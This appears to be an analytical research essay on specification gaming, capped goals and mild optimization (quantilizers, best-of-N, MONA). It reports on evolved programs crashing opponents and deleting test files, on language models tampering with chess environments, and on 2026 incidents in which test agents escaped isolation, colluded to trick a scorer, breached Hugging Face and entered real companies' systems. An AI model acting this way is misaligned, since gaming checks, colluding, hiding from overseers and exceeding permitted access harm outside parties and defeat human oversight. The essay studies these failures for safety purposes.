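This matters for coherence arguments, which say that an agent nobody can trick into a series of losing trades must act as if it maximized some utility function. That function need not be about the state of the world, since even a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards twitching. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) disputes the view of Rohin Shah and others that these arguments don't show advanced AI will tend to pursue favored outcomes. To conclude that an agent would flood the workshop, Grace would have to show that this force favors goals about the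 world over goals that include limits on the agent's actions.

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many different payoff functions would look like "trying to win" as long as an agent can only make chess moves. Few of them would still look that way if the agent could act in the world, and nothing in the training selects for those few. A MIRI staff member replied, agreeing that more optimization would not make a chess program dangerous and guessing that most theorem-proving programs are also safe. The concern was about systems that developers train for broad use.

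For such systems, a list of legal moves is hard to write. Chess has at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to move a piece from one square to another, apart from the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. A message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations. Nobody can check them one by one, and a rule that allowed only harmless messages would need a definition of harm. So deep's argument refutes the claim that mathematics forces every strong agent to optimize the whole world, but it leaves open whether people can restrict an agent enough to keep it safe while leaving it useful for work that a chess program cannot do.

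### When the options multiply

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many new options rather than a short list of moves. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, another companion page to their book, they argue that it would have so many that "practically every choice becomes extreme". Similarly, they say, nearly everything people in a technological society can eat would have been extreme by their ancestors' standards, and only a society with the right technology could invent ice cream. An AI that behaves strangely only in extreme situations therefore does not reassure them, because a superintelligence would always be in one.

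"Extreme" can describe either the means or the outcome here. An option that no human has had is an atypical means, but, as in the ice cream example, it need not lead to a result that nobody wants. A superintelligent agent could still fill the cauldron with four buckets, and it would choose another option only if that scored higher. If the payoff is capped at 1 and the ordinary plan works 99.9 percent of the time, no new option can add more than 0.001 to the expected payoff, so even a small penalty for drastic measures could outweigh the gain.

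If Anyone Builds It supports its claim with Russell's remark about unconstrained variables and a theorem from linear programming. The theorem guarantees a best solution at a corner when the payoff and the limits are linear, as they were for the wheat farmer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many real problems resemble this one. The cauldron problem doesn't when each safeguard carries a penalty, because each safeguard helps less than the last, and the agent stops at three even if it could build a million. The argument from wider options is strongest for goals without a cap, or for agents that aren't penalized for the side effects of their plans. To apply it to capped goals, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that advanced systems will pursue tiny gains in probability and that no workable penalty will stop them.

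### Does training produce such an agent?

The thought experiment assumes an agent that pursues one fixed goal regardless of the consequences. Developers train present systems by trial and error and keep the versions that behave well. They would discard a version that flooded the workshop to gain 0.0009 after its first demonstration. More harmful behavior would usually attract more attention, so an agent would benefit from extreme measures only if it became strong enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. On this view, training selects against such agents long before they reach that point, as long as their abilities grow gradually and taking over the world is difficult.

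People don't behave like the agent in the thought experiment either. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observed that someone cleaning the kitchen for five minutes may act like a single-minded optimizer, but someone who looks for a job for months often ends up wanting a different one. People are good at finding ways to reach their goals, and their goals change along the way. The commenter suggested that a trained AI might be similar, though human goals were only weak evidence for this.

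Selection can remove only behavior that developers notice and dislike. As Yudkowsky warned about the smiles, a weak system may look normal only because it can't yet carry out drastic plans. An agent that fills the cauldron with four buckets and leaves the floor dry may have learned to do no more than people want, or it may just be unable to build copies yet. People who claim that training solves the problem would need evidence from systems that could have carried out the drastic plan and would have gained by it, but still chose the buckets.

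## Programs that won or scored by acting outside the game

Several real programs, like the agent in the workshop, have had a capped payoff and some way of affecting things outside their task. Not all of them stopped at the equivalent of four buckets.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a noughts-and-crosses tournament. A player needed five in a row to win, and the board had no edges. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, and includes one about an entry in this tournament.

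Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves. This entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding allowed enormous coordinates. It evolved to win many games by making its first move extremely far from everything else. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

Suppose an opponent stores the smallest square board that holds every mark, using one byte of memory per cell. A move 1,000 cells away both horizontally and vertically then makes the board take up a megabyte. At 100,000 cells away, the board takes up 10 gigabytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

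The move was legal, but people would almost never play it, because a mark that far away does nothing to make or block a row. The result was recorded as an ordinary win, but something unusual had happened in the memory of the opponent's computer, which is not part of noughts and crosses. Like Stockfish, the network could only output a move, but that move went to a program that could break. A person could therefore have described everything the network was able to do and still have wrongly thought that it could not affect anything outside the game.

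Evolution kept the networks that won, whatever the reason, and nothing in the process was aimed at causing crashes. Against opponents that could handle distant squares, the same opening would have wasted a turn, and selection would have removed it.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. A proper repair would have earned the same score, so the payoff was capped here too.

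Unlike the previous two programs, language models have some idea of what people mean by a game of chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave each model a computer on which it could play and told it to win against a strong chess engine, which it had little hope of beating by ordinary play. Some models interfered with the software environment that held the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before acting, often did this without prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

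The payoff was again only a win, and the effects stayed inside the test computer. Someone who wanted to see good chess would be disappointed, but nobody else would notice. But in 2026, agents with similarly limited goals could reach the internet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The agent either passes or fails, so the payoff is capped. Under the agents' instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, the named weakness can't be used to break in, so agents given those tasks had no legitimate way to pass.

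Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They started several large projects to trick the scorer or tamper with it. One of these grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and about 700 agents joined.

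OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer checking how an agent got its flag, although the agents had expected one. Any agent could have received a full score by submitting its flag. That would still have been cheating, but it would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

At Hugging Face, the agents reached private database records and private code repositories and shared them with one another. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

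To find out why agents took part, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
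| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 percent, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or other agents' records. An AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same system. Nearly all the others ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The investigators could not run experiments on the prototype. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and agreed with them on seven questions to answer.

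Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One summed up its reasons for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

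Some of the agents' behavior suggests that they wanted more than to pass their own tests. Several agreed to risky experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others information about the scorer. They often had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Suppose such an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing by its own estimate, and its experiment would raise the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment would lose the agent at most 0.05 passes and gain the others 5. The payoff for each task was capped at one pass, but an agent that also valued the others' passes could gain hundreds, so the cap did much less to discourage drastic measures.

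OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in certain settings, which may explain this willingness to help, though the investigators did not look into it. Other agents pursued their own interests. One was about to try an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after working out that it would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20 percent. The agent with the cauldron would likewise decide against flooding the workshop if flooding made failure more likely.

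### Four incidents with Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which a model entered real systems. Each task was to retrieve a flag in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look.

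| Model | Effects outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's live database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Entered the system of an unrelated company | The model recognized that the company was real and stopped |
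| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of an outsider's system and read one person's private information | The model used up its budget of text |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to check it for threats. The harm could easily have been worse if ordinary users had installed the software first.

The investigation found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond finding the flag, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. It did find recklessness, a readiness to risk harm to finish the task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the models carry on.

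In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed its view in the later assessment, conceding that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's steps clearly stated that the systems were real. The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, with stronger signs that the network was real. It mentioned that possibility in about 88 percent of the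 reruns, up from about 11 percent, but still acted outside the test in about 45 percent of them, as often as before. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that it had reached the public internet, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Whether Opus 4.7 contacted the company depended on permission. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of contact from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining contact was just reading. An explicit ban from the operator ended the contact.

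In at least two of the incidents, the original task had become impossible. The internal model's target machine had shut down on schedule, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. The cauldron agent had the strongest reason to take drastic measures when its ordinary plan was unreliable, and in these two incidents the ordinary plan could not succeed at all. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, and tried seven more times later, but the command did not work. When researchers reran the internal model with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Having an acceptable way to stop seems to have removed much of the pressure, at least for that model.

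### Large effects without a maximum

Each task's score was capped at a win, a pass or full marks, but the effects outside the task had no such limit. The final state *s* can be divided into *g*, which determines the score, and *w*, which is everything else, so the payoff is u(*g*). In a sealed game, the agent's actions can change only *g*. In an unsealed game, they can also change *w*, and no change in *w*, however large, affects the payoff.

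Side effects are changes to *w* that a plan causes but the payoff doesn't count. Because of them, unusual means can produce an extreme outcome even if the goal is modest. AlphaGo's move 37 could only put a stone on a board. An agent that publishes malicious software or copies a company's records changes the world even if it never finds its flag.

How far these changes go depends mainly on what the program can reach and what its plan needs. The distant move in noughts and crosses crashed a student's program, and the agents at OpenAI entered the systems of several companies. The second outcome is far from what anyone intends when taking a test, but in both cases the goal was a result that counts as one success.

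In edge instantiation, an optimizer pushes some quantity in the world as high as possible, as in the example of a universe full of tiny smiles. None of these agents was trying to do that. Opus 4.7 downloaded user records to find one name, and it had no use for more records once it had that name. The agent that organized much of the cheating at OpenAI seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and their test. The attack as a whole also faded, but that is weaker evidence, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

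Of the 100 agents, 66 sought infrastructure or credentials, which fits Wentworth's view that most workable plans for hard tasks involve gaining resources. Someone who expects worse from stronger systems could cite this result, and with more time these agents might have collected a lot more. But they sought access to pass a test, and would have had no reason to keep collecting once a flag was accepted. Showing edge instantiation would require a case in which the score kept rising with the amount taken.

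### Only faulty tests?

Many people who work in security blame the way the tests were run. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story", a description he repeats in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic's July account described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its test. On this view, the models were doing what a hacking exercise asks of them, and the people who ran the exercise had failed to contain them.

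This is largely right about what would have prevented the harm. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test had been cut off from the internet as planned. Solvable tasks and a clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped too.

The configuration error made the models' behavior possible but doesn't explain it, and Anthropic's later assessment treats that behavior as a second failure that the error exposed. The assessment's best evidence comes from giving different models the same kind of faulty test. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face situation, none of the released models Anthropic tested carried out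 the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating did so in 38 percent of runs.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often models would do such things in normal use. The program that ran the simulations was meant to provoke bad behavior, and the models that did severe harm in the flag exercise had usually concluded, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. But the tests had similar flaws for all the models, so those flaws can't explain the differences between them.

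In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Like the others, this version ran without the safeguards that block hacking in ordinary use.

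OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar attacks as agents become more capable. Controls also depend on people recognizing a problem when they see it. On June 27, almost two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

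## Quantilizers: what keeping to typical choices guarantees, and what it costs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things that hardly anyone taking a test would do. An agent that built copies of itself to fill a cauldron would also be doing something very unusual. One possible remedy is to let a system choose only among actions that people would plausibly take. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into an exact rule in a 2016 paper and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer.

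### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected payoff and, starting from the best, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches a chosen fraction *q*. It then picks at random from these actions, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base distribution describes people, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 imitates them, and one with *q* at 0.1 imitates the best tenth of what they do. As *q* shrinks toward zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that considers only actions people might take.

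The cauldron shows how this works, with invented figures for what people would do.

| Plan | Share of people who choose it | Chance of a full cauldron | Quantilizer's probability at *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build copies | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.001 |
| Carry four buckets and keep watch | 0.0499 | 0.9995 | 0.499 |
| Carry four buckets and leave | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Carry three buckets by mistake | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

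The first two plans make up 0.05 of the 0.1, and the third supplies the rest. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the last column. This quantilizer fills the cauldron 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people. It builds copies once in 1,000 attempts, while a maximizer would build them every time.

Someone has to set a satisficer's threshold in advance, whereas a quantilizer's threshold follows from how well people do. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarizes Taylor's work, points out that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximizer, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

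### The bound on harm

Let D(*a*) be the base probability of an action and Q(*a*) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. An action above the cutoff gets D(*a*)/*q*, an action at the cutoff gets that or less, and the others get nothing. So for every action

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Now suppose each action has a cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which the payoff may ignore completely. The quantilizer's expected harm is

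Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*) / *q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

If people cause an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 causes an expected harm of at most 0.01. If the harm is a disaster that either happens or doesn't, the chance is 1 in 1,000 with people and at most 1 in 100 with the quantilizer. With *q* at 0.001, the limit rises to 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out even a certain disaster.

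That worst case is possible. If one human action in 1,000 is disastrous and also has the highest payoff, the second quantilizer always takes it. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring actions than among the rest, the expected harm stays at 0.001 for any *q*. The designer can rely on the bound without knowing which of these is true, or even what the harm is.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected payoff. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains why. A designer who knows only the average harm of human actions has to allow for the possibility that a single action causes all of it. To keep the guarantee, the designer must limit the probability of each action *a* to at most D(*a*)/*q*. Within that limit, the expected payoff is highest if the top-scoring action gets as much probability as possible, then the next best,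 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer chooses.

The protection covers only disasters that come from rare actions. Suppose that, to clear weeds, one gardener in 10,000 would use a flamethrower, one in 10,000 would borrow goats, and one in ten would spray a common weedkiller. With *q* at 0.1, a quantilizer uses the flamethrower in at most one garden in 1,000, and the same limit applies to the goats. But it may spray weedkiller in every garden, including one where a storm washes the weedkiller into the village well.

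### Move 37 under the bound

Google estimated that the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 was 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer choosing among human moves with *q* at 0.1 would therefore play it at most 1 time in 1,000, even if it had calculated that the move was the best on the board. To be sure of playing the move, it would need a *q* of 1 in 10,000 or less. With a base harm of 0.001, the bound on expected harm would then be at least 10. If the harm is the probability of a disaster, that bound rules out nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1.

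In Go this caution adds no safety, because a legal move affects only the game, and move 37 led to an ordinary win. A quantilizer can't make an exception for move 37, because it uses only an action's payoff and base probability, and a brilliant move may have the same values for both as a hidden disaster. A designer who knows that moves can't affect anything outside the game has no reason to use a quantilizer for it.

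A quantilizer loses more performance on harder tasks. Finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33 bits of information, and a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 supplies only 3.3 bits. If a cure for cancer were that rare among the plans people would propose, the quantilizer would find it at most once in a billion tries. It is better suited to tasks where the best tenth of human attempts would be good enough.

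### One move or a whole game

The factor of 10 applies to a single choice. In a Go game of 150 turns, a quantilizer would make 75 choices, and if it quantilized each one separately, the factor could apply 75 times. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps in a row, each of which one person in ten would take. People would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. If each step has the highest payoff at its turn, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would complete it every time.

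MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading, where correlations between days can make the total harm greater than the bound for one day suggests.

Quantilizing over whole policies restores the bound, because the agent then makes only one choice. The ten-step disaster would happen at most once in a billion attempts. But the agent would play only about as well as humans do in the best tenth of their games, far below AlphaGo's standard.

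### Carey's three tasks

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the first experiments with human demonstrations. Carey ranked recorded attempts at a task by a proxy score and built quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the top fraction. Carey then compared the quantilizers with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with programs trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

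In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on a hill as fast as possible. Hopper is a simulated robot that has to stay upright and move forward. The third task was Video Pinball, an Atari game where a program can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey imagined a designer who wanted a high score without this trick, and subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped.

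| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

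The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks, but plain imitation beat the quantilizers in two of them. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the quantilizers outperformed the baselines.

In theory, the guarantee was strongest for Video Pinball. Carey splits the designer's true goal into the proxy and a hidden reward, which covers everything the proxy leaves out. If the hidden reward is never positive, it acts like the cost in Taylor's bound. Only Video Pinball meets this condition, because avoiding the bumper trick earns no bonus. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden rewards with any known upper limit, but the guarantee weakens as the limit rises.

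The guarantee fails if the hidden reward has no upper limit. Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden reward of +100 and half have −100, so that they average zero and look harmless. If the proxy happens to favor the second half, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 copies only that half and averages −100. Replacing 100 with a million would make the loss far larger, yet the demonstrations would still average zero. Exact imitation would copy both halves in their original proportions and so also average zero.

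Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. People whose robots leaned further forward tended to do better at the real task, so choosing demonstrations by the proxy gave good ones to copy. A small *q* leaves few demonstrations to learn from. The top 1 percent is about 38 attempts in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which may explain part of the disappointing results.

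### From demonstrations to language models

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines quantilizing in settings where the agent observes a false reward in some states, as it did in the lagoon in the boat race. The paper concludes that quantilizing can help when states with truly high rewards far outnumber those with false ones. If 1,000 states appear to have a high reward and ten of those rewards are false, an agent that picks a state at random from the 1,000 will pick a false one 1 percent of the time, while a maximizer may go straight to a false one.

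Carey's networks had only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations to copy. Language models learn from far more human behavior, and best-of-*N* selection, a close relative of the quantilizer, is now a common way to improve their answers. A model writes *N* answers, and a scoring program keeps the best. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this method as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. It obeys a similar bound, because an answer can be selected only if it appears among the *N* draws, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its base probability.

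Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's answers fools the scorer. The chance of at least one exploit is about 0.7 percent among 75 answers and 63 percent among 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-*N* can return only what the base model might have written, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability under the base model and the number of draws.

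Recent experiments show the same trade-off. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the method to models that control robots and found that larger values of *N* led to more frequent selection of actions that the scorer had overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer version that chooses at random but gives higher-scoring answers a greater chance, so that one overrated answer doesn't determine the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, and reports that a fairly strong penalty reduces exploitation of the scorer's errors while keeping most of the benefit of extra draws.

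Leaving the base distribution alone is sometimes best, as in two of Carey's tasks. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes a small language model solving school mathematics problems with a scorer so poorly suited to the task that the best *N* was 1, because any selection made the answers worse.

Developers also keep models near a base distribution during training. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's behavior diverges from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and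 nearly everything else scores zero, a very rare answer with the top reward can become more than 20,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would make it at most ten times as likely.

Another line of work does not rank choices by payoff. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total within a chosen range, so a higher total is not automatically better.

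### Whose choices are typical?

These limits are all relative to the base distribution. If people doing a task already cause a disaster one time in ten, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 might cause it every time and still stay within the bound. The designer also rarely has the true human distribution, so must use a model trained to predict people.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers such a model as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs many hypotheses about the person it imitates. One hypothesis is that the person always behaves normally. Another is that the person behaves normally until some particular event first happens, then does whatever maximizes the reward. Each extra bit needed to describe this exception halves the second hypothesis's initial weight, so a 20-bit exception leaves it with about a millionth of the first's. Both hypotheses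 make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data on normal behavior can rule out the second.

The predictor must therefore give some probability to actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a KL penalty can exploit this after any simple event that has not happened before. Unless the penalty is strict, the agent can switch to pursuing near-maximal reward while incurring only a small penalty. They also trained an agent against the language model Mixtral and found that it exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

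A quantilizer over whole policies does better in this example if *q* is moderate. With *q* at 0.1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million possibility to at most ten in a million. The cap gives no protection if *q* is itself one in a million. Cohen and colleagues propose a different base, an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run the ideal version.

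Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent, including quantilizers, tend to seek power, in the sense of reaching states that keep many options open. In their example, Pac-Man can either be killed immediately by a ghost or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A quantilizer that starts with equal probabilities and uses a *q* of one third always takes the outcome worth 10, so it survives in four of the six cases. That majority grows as survival makes more outcomes available.

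The theorem's proof for quantilizers requires a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Such a distribution resembles Wentworth's list of every possible plan for curing cancer, in which plans that gain power are common. People don't choose evenly from all possible outcomes. If one person in 10,000 would respond to a task by seizing power, a quantilizer based on people with *q* at 0.1 would do so at most one time in 1,000, whatever the payoff. The theorem is a good reason not to build a quantilizer on random plans, but it doesn't undermine the bound for one built on human choices.

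### Approval in place of imitation

An agent could also go beyond what people usually do, but only in ways that people understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method of this kind from Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

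One test of MONA uses a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the cheating route takes 20, they score 0.92 and 1.80, so ordinary training teaches the agent to cheat. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and gets little approval, and the second box goes in too late to count toward that step's reward.

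The other two experiments used language models. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that nearly any program would pass. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. In the other experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from its summaries. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, while the MONA model did about as well as possible without that information.

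MONA depends on keeping results out of the overseer's judgment. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden hints returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. An agent can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

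In the garden example, MONA would handle the goats and the flamethrower better than a quantilizer would. An overseer can see why goats would clear the weeds, even if few people would think of using them, and would refuse the flamethrower. The weedkiller is still a problem, because an overseer who doesn't foresee the storm will approve it.

Move 37 would probably be lost as well. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, because top players at first took it for a mistake. They argue that MONA agents could still surpass people, since judging a good plan is easier than inventing one, but would miss excellent strategies that nobody can understand in advance. In January 2025, a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, when they thought people could probably still detect and correct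 such cheating before it did catastrophic harm.

MONA's effect on performance will depend on the overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked DeepMind's released results for a neural-network version of the camera test. Ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5 percent of games, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced none and achieved the intended result in 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it achieved the intended result in only 11.9 percent of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in DeepMind's experiment, so much of the drop may come from the short training.

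## An insulin simulator: nearly ordinary actions, extreme results

The gardener's weedkiller reached the village well because of an unlucky storm, and a limit on unusual choices would not have prevented it. An optimizer can produce a similarly extreme result without bad luck if its payoff favors a long series of small steps in the wrong direction. AlphaGo played moves that people almost never play, but the result was an ordinary win. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the reverse, a program that gives nearly normal doses of insulin and drives a simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

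The simulator models people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin injections to keep their blood glucose from rising too high. The program uses the patient's recent glucose readings and past doses to choose the next dose. The true goal is to keep a standard measure of health risk low, but the proxy used in training prioritizes keeping the cost of insulin down, so a slightly smaller dose can score better. Laidlaw and colleagues based the standard for an ordinary dose on a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, not on human decisions. They trained a network to imitate this controller and used it as the base policy.

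They then compared the base policy with a policy that had optimized the proxy. The two gave similar doses, though the optimized policy was more likely to give slightly less insulin. The resulting glucose levels were vastly different. Someone checking the doses one at a time would have found little wrong, but a long record of them would have looked odd because so many were slightly low.

### How small departures add up

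Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of entering a bad state it can never leave. The chance that it has entered that state after *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent after 10 steps, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. A reviewer who looked at only one step would see the policy behave normally 99 times in 100.

Glucose tends to drift rather than jump, but the effect is similar. If every dose leaves the level one unit higher than the ordinary dose would, and nothing corrects the difference, the level will be 100 units too high after 100 doses. Correcting it takes extra insulin, which the proxy counts as a cost.

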